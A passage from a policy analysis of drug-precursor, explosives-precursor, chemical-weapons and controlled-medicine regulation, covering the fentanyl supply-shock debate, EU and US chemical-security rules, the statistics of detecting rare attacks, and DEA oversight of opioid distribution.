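Displacement takes time, but people buying cold medicine must follow the new rules from the first day. Blemings and Scott Cunningham, who also worked on the Mississippi study, centre their argument on this difference in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (2024). They think precursor controls were probably cost-effective at first, but the benefits shrank as producers adjusted, while the restrictions on cold medicine buyers stayed in place and may have offset much of the early gain.

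The invented chemical rule from the start of this reference can show how this happens. Suppose its compliance and exclusion costs (C + E) stay the same while displacement grows over four years:

| Year | Displacement (d) | Harm prevented | C + E | Net benefit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $40m | $25m | +$15m | +$15m |
| 2 | 50% | $20m | $25m | −$5m | +$10m |
| 3 | 75% | $10m | $25m | −$15m | −$5m |
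| 4 | 100% | $0 | $25m | −$25m | −$30m |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

Giommoni and colleagues accept that no intervention is permanent but reply that even a temporary disruption can prevent substantial harm. The table is consistent with that. Someone spared an overdose in the first year has still benefited, whatever producers do in the fourth. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns whether to adopt a control and the other mostly how long to keep it. In the table's example, the government should adopt the rule and repeal it after a year. In practice it would struggle to know when to repeal it, because nobody observes d directly.

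Blemings and Cunningham's argument is strongest against retail rules, which burden millions of ordinary buyers. Closing a supplier that diverts chemicals, as the US government did in 1995, creates a much smaller permanent burden. Their argument also fits drug consumption better than home laboratories. In Mississippi, the fall in small laboratories lasted throughout the two years that researchers studied, and the reduction in fires and endangered children presumably lasted too.

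### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Most of this evidence concerns methamphetamine, whose producers adapt unusually fast. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin, is a more recent and much larger test. US deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, to a peak of about 76,000 a year in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third.

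Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science*, that a shortage of fentanyl caused much of the fall in overdose deaths. Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, who had asked in 2003 for better confirmation of precursor effects, are co-authors, and this time they had several indicators. Petrova (2026) describes these in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. The average purity of fentanyl powder seized by US authorities fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 11 percent at the end of 2024. Dealers who run short often dilute a drug instead of raising its price. The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, although police had strong political reasons to keep looking for the drug.

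Drug users also reported shortages. Vangelov and Reuter's *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* counted threads mentioning "drought" on a Reddit fentanyl forum. The word appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (0.1 percent) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (3.6 percent) over the next 16 months. Reddit users are not a representative sample of people who take fentanyl, but they had no obvious reason to start inventing shortages.

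Most American fentanyl arrives finished from Mexico, while Canadian producers import precursors and make the drug themselves. Canadian opioid deaths, hospital admissions and ambulance calls all began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, which a crackdown at the US–Mexico border should not have caused. Canadian dealers also started replacing fentanyl with chemically related drugs, as one would expect in a shortage. Mexican and Canadian producers both rely on precursors from China, so Vangelov and colleagues suspect that the disruption began there.

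#### The link to China

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to cooperate against suppliers of fentanyl precursors. China then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also removed online advertisements for precursors and warned chemical companies about illicit buyers. In 2025 the DEA reported that Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign customers and that many fentanyl producers in Mexico were struggling to obtain some key precursors.

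The dates are a problem, because deaths began falling months before the two presidents met. Keith Humphreys, a co-author, suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. That is possible, but little is known about what Chinese officials did in 2023. The new precursor listings of September 2024 and July 2025 came too late to have started the decline. In Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026), Reuter said only that "we thought we could make a case".

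#### A regional test

In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested whether overdose deaths followed fentanyl purity in each part of the United States. They reasoned that if weaker fentanyl explains the fall in deaths, stronger fentanyl should have raised deaths beforehand. The DEA's national figure for powder purity rose from 12.8 percent in July 2022 to 25.8 percent in September 2023, then fell to 11.2 percent a year later.

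| Region | Change in fentanyl death rate while purity doubled | Change while purity fell |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

*Changes from July 2022 to September 2023 and from October 2023 to September 2024, from Dasgupta and colleagues.*

Deaths rose along with purity only in the West. Elsewhere, deaths were already falling by mid-2023, so a shortage that began then cannot have started the decline there. In *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, Dasgupta (2026) counts 45 states where death rates peaked before mid-2023.

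Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. Dasgupta and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.63 between deaths and consumer price inflation, which is not a plausible cause of the poisonings. Many things rose during the pandemic and fell after it, so any two of them will tend to be correlated.

The purity figures are doubtful. In 2023 the DEA directed its testing towards seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than street drugs, so some of the peak may be due to the sampling. This weakens the case for a supply shock, but also the regional test. If purity did not double before September 2023, it means little that deaths did not rise with it. The test also had only 15 months of data for the rise and 12 for the fall, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

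The right-hand column of the table shows that deaths fell by nearly half in all four regions in the year after October 2023, including those where they had recently been rising or falling slowly. This suggests a common cause but does not establish that the cause was a shortage.

Urine tests provide evidence independent of the DEA. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) reports that fentanyl concentrations among patients in addiction treatment fell by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. Patients were evidently taking in less fentanyl, either because the drugs were weaker or because they were using less of them.

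#### Rival explanations

Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, compared several other possible causes. Reuter has a stake in the answer, but the figures are informative:

- **Naloxone**, which reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without a prescription in 2023. The share of naloxone-related ambulance calls in which somebody had already given it rose only from about 16 to 20 percent, while the calls themselves fell by 25 to 30 percent. There seem to have been fewer overdoses, not just more rescues.
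- **Buprenorphine**, a treatment for opioid addiction, became easier to prescribe in January 2023. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients barely changed.
- **Xylazine**, an animal sedative that causes severe wounds, appeared in about 20 percent of fentanyl powder in early 2022 and almost 40 percent two years later. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, changing how they took the drug or abstaining.
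- **A smaller population at risk** is plausible after 403,000 fentanyl deaths between 2015 and 2023. But New York City had already suffered heavily by 2019, and its overdose deaths still doubled over the next three years.

Another possibility is that overdose deaths were returning to their long-run trend after a surge during the pandemic. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who had identified that trend, argue this in a reply to Vangelov and colleagues, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. However, Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, found that deaths in 2024 were well below the trend. A general recovery from the pandemic also doesn't easily explain why deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed roughly flat.

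The evidence indicates that fentanyl supply was disrupted, and that this probably sped up a decline in overdose deaths already under way in much of the country. It does not establish that Chinese controls caused the disruption. Total US overdose deaths fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, so even if the disruption accounted for only a quarter of the drop, it prevented about 6,400 deaths in one year.

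#### Deaths since 2024

Deaths have continued to fall. Dasgupta gives an estimate of 66,937 for the 12 months to April 2026, 40.5 percent below the August 2023 peak. The decline has lasted well over two years, longer than the effect of most methamphetamine controls. The Partnership to End Addiction points out that Vangelov and colleagues cannot explain why producers have not found other suppliers, for instance in India. Producers may also switch to nitazenes, a different family of potent opioids that require other precursors, according to the Cato article.

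The national figures also hide a reversal in the West. Tanz and colleagues found that fentanyl concentrations in patients' urine there fell by 59 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 percent over the next two years, to about 50 percent above their initial level. Over roughly the same period, powder, which is usually stronger, replaced counterfeit pills in much of the region's supply. Overdose deaths in several western states began rising in late 2024. Nationally, deaths fell by 12 percent in the year to March 2026, but *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that they rose in 430 counties.

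## Controls against rare attacks with chemicals

Attacks with home-made explosives or poison gas are much rarer than drug overdoses, and most countries go years without one. Governments still restrict the chemicals used in such attacks because one attack can kill dozens or hundreds of people. They control these chemicals at much the same points as drug precursors, from the shop to the border, but find it much harder to tell whether the controls work.

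### European rules on explosives precursors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) has applied since February 2021, when it replaced a 2013 regulation. It bans members of the public from buying, importing, possessing or using nine substances above set concentrations, including hydrogen peroxide, nitric acid and ammonium nitrate. Anyone may buy a further nine substances, but sellers must watch for suspicious customers.

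For four of the nine restricted substances, a country may license members of the public to buy stronger products, up to a second limit. Applicants must show that they need the product for a legitimate purpose. The authority also considers whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant would store the product, and any criminal convictions elsewhere in the EU. A licence lasts at most three years. The seller checks it at every sale and writes the amount sold on it. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), 16 EU countries have an outright ban and at least eight issue licences. Sweden licenses all four substances and Portugal only one.

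Businesses and farmers don't need a licence, but the seller must ask who they are, what trade they are in and what they want the substance for, then judge whether the answers are consistent. Any system that exempts professionals has a weak point, because an attacker may set up a business to qualify. Anders Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in July 2011 and then killed 69 more in a shooting attack, had set up a farm business to buy fertiliser.

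Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use or who insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale, but must still report it to a national contact point that is open day and night. The same deadline applies to reporting significant thefts and disappearances of the chemicals. Each country sets its own penalties. In Ireland, a seller who fails to report commits an offence under the *European Union (Marketing and Use of Explosives Precursors) Regulations 2026*.

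### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member countries. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals that are not on the treaty's three lists, called schedules. The treaty has these lists because industry needs many of the same chemicals, and they determine how closely the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors peaceful production.

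| Schedule | Chemicals | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and close precursors with few or no peaceful uses | Small-scale production for research, medicine or protection only; inspection of declared sites; no transfers to non-members |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and have limited commercial production | Yearly declarations and inspections above a threshold; no trade with non-members |
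| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Yearly declarations and some inspections above a higher threshold; non-members must certify the end use |

Firms declare what they make to their government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Its inspectors visit a selection of plants, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 production. Before the pandemic they visited about 240 industrial sites a year. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

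The system works best on governments that cooperate. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under OPCW supervision. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons. In several attacks its forces used an industrial chemical too common to be listed on any schedule. Inspections of declared plants give little protection against a hidden workshop. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had bought its chemicals through companies it owned.

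The Australia Group is an informal arrangement for controlling exports, with no treaty or inspectors. Several governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran that were made with materials bought from Western firms. It now has 42 countries and the EU as members. Members agree on common lists of precursors, production equipment and dangerous pathogens, and each requires a licence to export them under its own law. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so a refused buyer cannot simply go to another member. The buyer can still try China or Russia, which are not members but have their own export controls.

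### Two American programmes

The United States has no equivalent of the European sales rules. In 1995 a bomb made with ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. In a spending act for 2008, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate sales of the chemical. Three and a half years later, DHS published a proposed rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011). Every buyer and seller would have had to register, and DHS would have screened them for links to terrorism.

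The rule has never taken effect. The department collected comments until December 2011 and published technical assessments by Sandia National Laboratories in 2019, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS responsible for the rule. The regulatory agenda in the Federal Register of February 2024 still listed it at the proposal stage. In its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025), DHS moved it to "Long-Term Actions", a category for rules that an agency does not expect to act on within a year.

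The second programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), protected sites that held dangerous chemicals. Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008) noted that CFATS did not control sales or transfers, a gap the ammonium nitrate rule was meant to fill. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes how CFATS worked. Facilities reported their holdings of more than 300 chemicals, and CISA designated about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Those facilities had to write a security plan that met 18 standards for things such as fences, access control and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

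The programme depended on owners to report themselves. In April 2013 an explosion killed 15 people at a fertiliser business in West, Texas. The business stored ammonium nitrate and had never reported it to DHS.

CFATS lapsed in late July 2023 when the Senate left for its summer recess without taking up a House bill to renew it, according to MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*, a notice from a Maryland security centre. In January 2025 the government withdrew a proposed revision of the rules, as Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025) reported. Congress had not restored the programme by September 2026. CISA offers voluntary help instead, but its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

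Regulated companies want the programme back. *Congress Must Act*, by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main association, calls CFATS an important tool against terrorism. For the companies and associations that GAO interviewed, the biggest loss was that the government no longer checks workers and unescorted visitors against its terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot consult themselves.

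CISA has not assessed the effects of the lapse. Researchers might have compared thefts and security failures before and after it, but the inspections that would have supplied the data ended with the programme. When GAO tried to use the older records, it found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form.

### How long it takes to detect a halving

Even perfect records would have provided little evidence of whether controls reduce attacks. Suppose a country suffers one chemical attack every five years on average, and a new law cuts that to one every ten years. If attacks occur independently and at random, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the expected number is m, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ.

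At the old rate, the country would expect three attacks in 15 years, and the chance of none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. Researchers conventionally require a result that would occur by chance no more than 5 percent of the time, so they would need at least 15 years without an attack to conclude that the rate had fallen. But if the law had halved the rate, the country would still expect 1.5 attacks in that time. The chance of none would be e⁻¹·⁵, or 22 percent, so researchers would miss the law's effect nearly four times in five.

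A longer record allows a few attacks and still counts as evidence of a fall:

| Years of data after the law | Attacks expected at the old rate | Most attacks that would still indicate a fall | Chance of detecting a true halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | None possible | 0% |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 22% |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 44% |
| 75 | 15 | 8 | 66% |
| 100 | 20 | 12 | 79% |

*One-sided test at the 5 percent level, assuming that researchers know the old rate exactly.*

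If the law cut attacks by half, researchers would need about a century of data to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. If they also had to estimate the old rate from the years before the law, they would need roughly 180 years of data from before it and another 180 from after.

Ten similar countries could together supply a century of data in ten years. However, the EU's rules took effect across the EU at once, so there are no late adopters to compare, and the effects of anything else that changed across Europe in those years could be mistaken for theirs. Such changes can be large. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism agenda, reports 57 terrorist incidents of all kinds in the EU in 2019, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. If the underlying rate had stayed at the average of these three figures, chance would typically have moved the yearly count by only about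 nine.

### Reports, refusals and failed plots

Officials therefore rely on data about events that are more common than attacks. The EU regulation requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures on suspicious transactions, thefts, licences and inspections.

**Reports filed** show that sellers know the rules and that the reporting channel works, but a rise in reports can mean either that sellers are more vigilant or that more of their customers are dangerous. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), which proposed the present regulation, noted that reports had increased under the 2013 rules and that the amount of precursors available to the public had fallen. Terrorists still used precursors in attacks, including in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017.

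A single report can be very strong evidence if someone follows it up. In 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Agents found that he was planning a bombing, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. But the supplier had acted voluntarily, so the case is better evidence for reporting than for a legal duty to report. In Norway, customs officers gave Breivik's name to the security service months before the attack because he had made a small purchase from a Polish chemicals shop, but the service did not follow it up. An official inquiry concluded that the service could have become aware of Breivik earlier, but did not conclude that it could have prevented the attack.

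Refused purchases show that sellers use their power to refuse, but not whether the person refused was a terrorist or a hobbyist who explained the project badly, or whether that person then bought the chemical at another shop. American pharmacies blocked hundreds of thousands of pseudoephedrine sales in a year while the number of methamphetamine laboratories kept rising.

**Plots that failed for lack of materials** are the most direct evidence that controls work. Court records can show that a plotter looked for a restricted chemical, could not get it, and gave up or built something weaker. A few such cases are enough to prove that a control sometimes works, but they don't show what share of attacks it prevents, because they leave out people who were deterred at the start or switched methods unnoticed. It can also be hard to tell whether a bomb failed because the plotter lacked the right material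 or the skill.

Results of background checks have similar limits. CFATS screened about 500,000 people and identified 13 who were on the terrorist watchlist, according to the DHS reply printed in GAO's report. This is good evidence that the checks found people the government worried about, but it does not show that any of them was planning to attack a chemical plant.

### Attackers who switch

The main objection to these controls is that a determined attacker will use something else. The European Commission's *Delegated acts of the Commission under Regulation 2019/1148* (2023) gives some sign of this. It cites Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that terrorists were using one powerful home-made explosive less and making weaker mixtures more often. If the rules caused that change, they probably saved lives, since a weaker bomb usually kills fewer people. But Europol's observation does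 not establish the cause, and online instructions also influence what attackers make.

Attackers can also give up on chemicals altogether. *ProtectEU* notes the use of knives and vehicles, which need no special materials. These attacks often kill fewer people than a large bomb would, but in Nice in 2016, a man driving a lorry killed 86 people.

The EU can change its lists when attackers switch to a different chemical. The Commission can tighten a concentration limit or add a substance to the reporting list by itself, but needs new legislation to add one to the restricted list. A member state that sees a danger can restrict an unlisted substance immediately, and the Commission then has 60 days to overrule the measure. In practice the lists have changed little. The Commission added three substances to the reporting list in 2016. Between July 2019 and October 2023 it considered several more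 and added none.

A broader revision is under way. In its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), the European Commission promised a proposal in 2026, and the new rules may also cover other dangerous chemicals that attackers could use. The law required the Commission to finish evaluating the present regulation by 2 February 2026. Later that month, *ProtectEU* described the regulation as still under review.

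### Deciding without proof

When nobody can measure how many attacks a rule prevents, officials can calculate how many it would have to prevent to justify its cost. In its 2011 proposal, DHS estimated that the ammonium nitrate rule would cost between $300 million and $1.04 billion over ten years, or roughly $43 million to $148 million a year. At $10 million per death, a value in the range US agencies use, the 168 deaths in Oklahoma City amount to a loss of about $1.7 billion. The rule would then have to prevent one such attack every 11 to 39 years.

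The United States has gone more than 30 years without another ammonium nitrate bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City, even though the rule was not in force. At that rate, the value of the lives saved would probably be less than the rule's cost, unless that cost were near the bottom of the range and the rule stopped most such attacks. The case for the rule would be stronger if the comparison also counted injuries and damaged buildings, or if there were a real possibility of an attack much worse than Oklahoma City.

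The watchlist checks under CFATS look far better by the same test. They cost the government about $500,000 a year, though companies also had costs. Preventing a single attack of that size in 3,000 years would justify the government's spending. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the checks again on a voluntary basis. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026, citing legal and privacy problems and the resources the checks would need.

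## Controlled medicines and the licensing of every handler

Precursor rules control a few points in a supply chain and leave the rest fairly open, but US law on addictive medicines requires everyone who handles the drugs, from the manufacturer to the pharmacist, to register with the government. Only patients are exempt. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 created this "closed system", which is meant to keep each drug in the hands of someone accountable until it reaches a patient or is destroyed. The system had been in place for a quarter of a century when prescription opioids began to kill Americans in large numbers.

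### How a drug gets its schedule

The Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules, according to their medical use and their potential for abuse and dependence. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin and LSD, have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and people may lawfully handle them only in approved research. Schedule II drugs, such as oxycodone, fentanyl and cocaine, have about as high a potential for abuse but do have a medical use. The rules loosen progressively from there to Schedule V. Congress excluded alcohol and tobacco from the Act.

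The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) explains that the ordinary process for adding a drug to the schedules of controlled substances, or moving it between them, is slow. The DEA must first ask the health department for a scientific evaluation, which the FDA writes. The FDA's scientific findings bind the DEA, and if the FDA advises against controlling a drug, the DEA may not control it. The DEA then proposes a rule, takes comments and offers a hearing. In one court case, the plaintiffs documented that petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average.

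The government can also control a drug more quickly. In an emergency, the DEA can put a substance in Schedule I after 30 days' notice, for two years and sometimes a third, and no court may review the order. Congress can schedule a drug by passing a law, with no scientific findings at all. The law also treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it closely resembles one in Schedule I or II and is sold for human consumption. Precursor lists have no similar clause, so "designer precursors" can escape them.

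### One tablet from factory to patient

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides in advance how much oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, the United States may produce each year. The agency's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) allows 50,238 kilograms for sale in 2026. The agency divides the total among the firms that make the raw drug and sets separate quotas for the firms that turn it into tablets. It can also change a quota during the year. On 10 November 2026 it raised the limits for another opioid, hydromorphone, and for several stimulants, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Eyes Siegfried USA for Bulk Controlled Drug Production* (2026).

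The manufacturer renews its registration every year, keeps the drug in a safe or vault and counts its stock every two years. It sells the tablet to a wholesale distributor, which must also be registered, and a copy of the order goes to the DEA. Both firms report the transaction to a DEA database called ARCOS. The distributor then sells the tablet to a pharmacy. As with precursors, the distributor must look for and report suspicious orders, including any that differ from the pharmacy's normal pattern.

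A pharmacy needs a prescription from a registered doctor to dispense the tablet. The doctor may prescribe it only for a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist shares the responsibility for checking that purpose. In most states the doctor can also look up the patient in a prescription drug monitoring programme, a state database of the controlled drugs each patient has received, and some states require doctors to do so. The DEA has no national record of this kind, because ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy.

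The closed system ends once the patient has the tablet. Giving it to a friend is a crime, but nobody has to record where it went.

The controls apply to each handler, and a tablet passes at least four gatekeepers. These gatekeepers mostly check whether the next person in the chain holds a valid registration and whether the paperwork is in order. A tablet can pass every check and still go to somebody who will crush and inject it. Only the quota limits the total amount, and the DEA bases the quota largely on what the FDA and manufacturers expect doctors to prescribe.

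### Billions of lawful tablets

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone that releases the drug slowly, in 1996. Each tablet held a large dose, and crushing it released the whole dose at once. Purdue marketed it widely for chronic pain, when many doctors had come to believe that doctors were undertreating pain. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control* (2019). In 2007 Purdue and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug.

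The quota did not hold supply back. The DEA gave Purdue less than it asked for in 2002, but then raised the national limit for a decade while deaths were climbing:

| Year | US production quota for oxycodone (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 |
| 2013 | 153,750 |
| 2016 | 139,150 |
| 2017 | 101,500 |
| 2018 | 95,692 |
| 2026 | 50,238 |

*From the Office of the Inspector General and the DEA's 2026 order.*

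The public did not learn where the pills had gone until 2019, when a judge released ARCOS data after a year-long legal challenge by The Washington Post and the publisher of a West Virginia newspaper. CNN (2019) reported that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. Two more years of data brought the total to more than 100 billion. Six companies had shipped 76 percent of those pills, according to The Press Democrat's *More than 100 billion pain pills saturated US over nine years*. Shipments peaked in 2011 at 12.8 billion pills, or about 41 for every person in the country.

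The best-known examples come from West Virginia. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) found that distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills in ten years to pharmacies in Williamson, a town of about 3,000 people. A single pharmacy in Kermit, population 406, received almost 9 million in two years. Dividing pills by residents exaggerates the excess, because people drove in from elsewhere. Comparing similar pharmacies is fairer, and the DEA's analysis found that some received up to six times as much hydrocodone as the average rural pharmacy in the state.

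Nearly all these pills moved between registered firms, under a quota, with each shipment reported to the government. Some of those involved broke the law, including "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions with little pretence of medical care, and several distributors that neglected their duty to report. But much of the supply came from ordinary doctors treating patients who said they were in pain, which the closed system did not prohibit.

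#### What the gatekeepers earned

A distributor makes money only on the orders it ships. The regional wholesaler Miami-Luken sold the Kermit pharmacy more than $3 million worth of drugs a year for six years, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Leaders Expand Investigation into Alleged Pill Dumping in West Virginia*. The company's top executive, who had reason to want the sales, had also been responsible for flagging suspicious orders.

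Some distributors set limits on what a pharmacy could buy, then ignored them or raised them on request. VOA reported that in 2007 McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, sent the Kermit pharmacy an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, a rate 36 times McKesson's own monthly threshold. When a distributor cut off a pharmacy, another often supplied it instead, so the firm that refused lost the business without reducing the supply.

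According to a hearing statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), distributors argued that they did not create demand and simply filled orders from licensed pharmacies for prescriptions by licensed doctors. This fairly describes how the system divided the work, but that division was also its weakness. The distributor relied on the pharmacist, who relied on the doctor, and the DEA relied on state licensing boards. With 1.7 million registrants, the DEA approved most doctors and pharmacies that had a state licence and reported no past trouble, and rarely checked whether they were telling the truth.

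Penalties were too small to deter distributors. McKesson settled with the government in 2008 for $13.25 million, when its annual revenue was about $100 billion. Distributors faced large payments only after states and cities sued, and in 2022 the three largest finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion, payable over 18 years. Pharmacies now complain that distributors are too cautious, that they treat any increase in orders as suspicious and may end the contract, and that some patients cannot get their prescriptions filled as a result.

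#### What the DEA could see

The DEA had held the ARCOS data all along. Some firms reported only quarterly, and the agency often waited a full year for a complete set of records, but that delay does not explain a decade of growth. Its database of suspicious orders was much worse, with reports from only 8 of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because the others had sent theirs to local offices. When the Office of the Inspector General asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them.

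The DEA also used its strongest power, the immediate suspension order, less as the crisis grew. These orders immediately bar a registrant from handling controlled drugs. The agency issued 59 in the 2011 fiscal year and 6 in 2017. A former official attributed the earlier peak to two large operations against pill mills in Florida, but that explains only part of the fall. Outside Florida, the agency issued about 26 orders a year from 2010 to 2012 and about 8 a year over the next five years.

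The DEA's caution after a setback in court is a more likely cause of the decline. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked an order against Cardinal Health, another of the three large distributors, because the DEA had presented too little evidence. The agency won later that month after presenting more evidence, but staff said it became slower to issue orders. Congress raised the standard of proof in 2016, after most of the decline had happened.

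Even the revocation of a registration can be short-lived. A former registrant may apply again the next day, and the DEA then has to prove that the applicant is unfit. One doctor who had lost a registration for serious misconduct moved to another state and got a new one, over the objections of the office that had handled the first case.

A 2018 law requires the DEA to estimate how much of five opioids is diverted and to lower their quotas accordingly. The agency has also asked firms to report to ARCOS monthly, though the rules still allow quarterly reports. It proposed a rule on suspicious orders in 2020 but had not finalized it as of January 2025.

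### Databases that prescribers must check

State prescription databases were meant to stop "doctor shopping", in which a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors who don't know about each other. For years, most studies found no effect on opioid use or overdoses, partly because few doctors checked the databases. A year after Florida opened its database, fewer than one doctor in ten had created a login.

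Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, distinguished states that only had a prescription database from those that also required prescribers to consult it. They used claims from 2007 to 2013 from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Ten states introduced a requirement at different dates in that period, so the study could compare states with and without one over time. When New York introduced its requirement, daily searches of its database rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

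Prescription databases had no effect where doctors were not required to check them. Where checks were required, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8 percent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 percent. Fewer people obtained over seven months' supply in half a year. The broadest laws, which made doctors check every patient, reduced excessive quantities the most, but even laws that required a check only when a doctor was suspicious reduced doctor shopping.

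Buchmueller and Carey ran several checks that make the result more credible. States with and without the requirement had generally followed similar trends beforehand. Dropping any one state from the analysis made little difference. The laws also had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, as expected if they acted on opioid misuse and not on medical care in general.

Opioid poisonings did not fall by a statistically significant amount, perhaps partly because few patients had been using many prescribers. In 2008 only about 2 percent of Medicare beneficiaries got commonly abused drugs from five or more prescribers, so an 8 percent reduction in that share would affect fewer than two beneficiaries in a thousand. Some patients also got around the rule. States seldom shared their data, and residents of states with a requirement began to get more of their opioids from prescribers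 across state lines.

In *Effects of Opioid-Related Policies on Opioid Utilization, Nature of Medical Care*, Neumark and Savych found that the requirement also reduced opioid use among people injured at work. Limits on the length of a first prescription hardly changed how many of these workers received opioids, but those who did used less.

Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, in *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?*, compared Kentucky, which in 2012 introduced a broad requirement that doctors check patients' prescription records, with neighbouring Indiana. Up to 40 percent of doctors who had prescribed few opioids stopped altogether, though they accounted for little of the total decline. Most of the decline came from doctors who kept prescribing opioids, but to about 16 percent fewer patients. They were especially likely to stop prescribing to patients who had been seeing several doctors,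 but they also cut back on patients whose records showed no such pattern. The rule therefore seems to have worked partly by giving doctors information and partly by making opioids more trouble to prescribe.

By 2020, doctors and pharmacists were searching the databases more than 910 million times a year, according to O'Reilly's *44% drop in opioid Rx since 2011, but overdoses spike. Here's why*. If each search took only one minute, that would be about 15 million hours of work a year.

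### The reformulation of OxyContin

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve, and therefore to snort or inject. Patients could still swallow the tablets whole. This kind of control seems close to ideal because it hinders misuse without refusing any patient. Because the change took effect almost everywhere at once, researchers could not compare early and late adopters, so they compared places where OxyContin misuse had been common with places where it had been rare.

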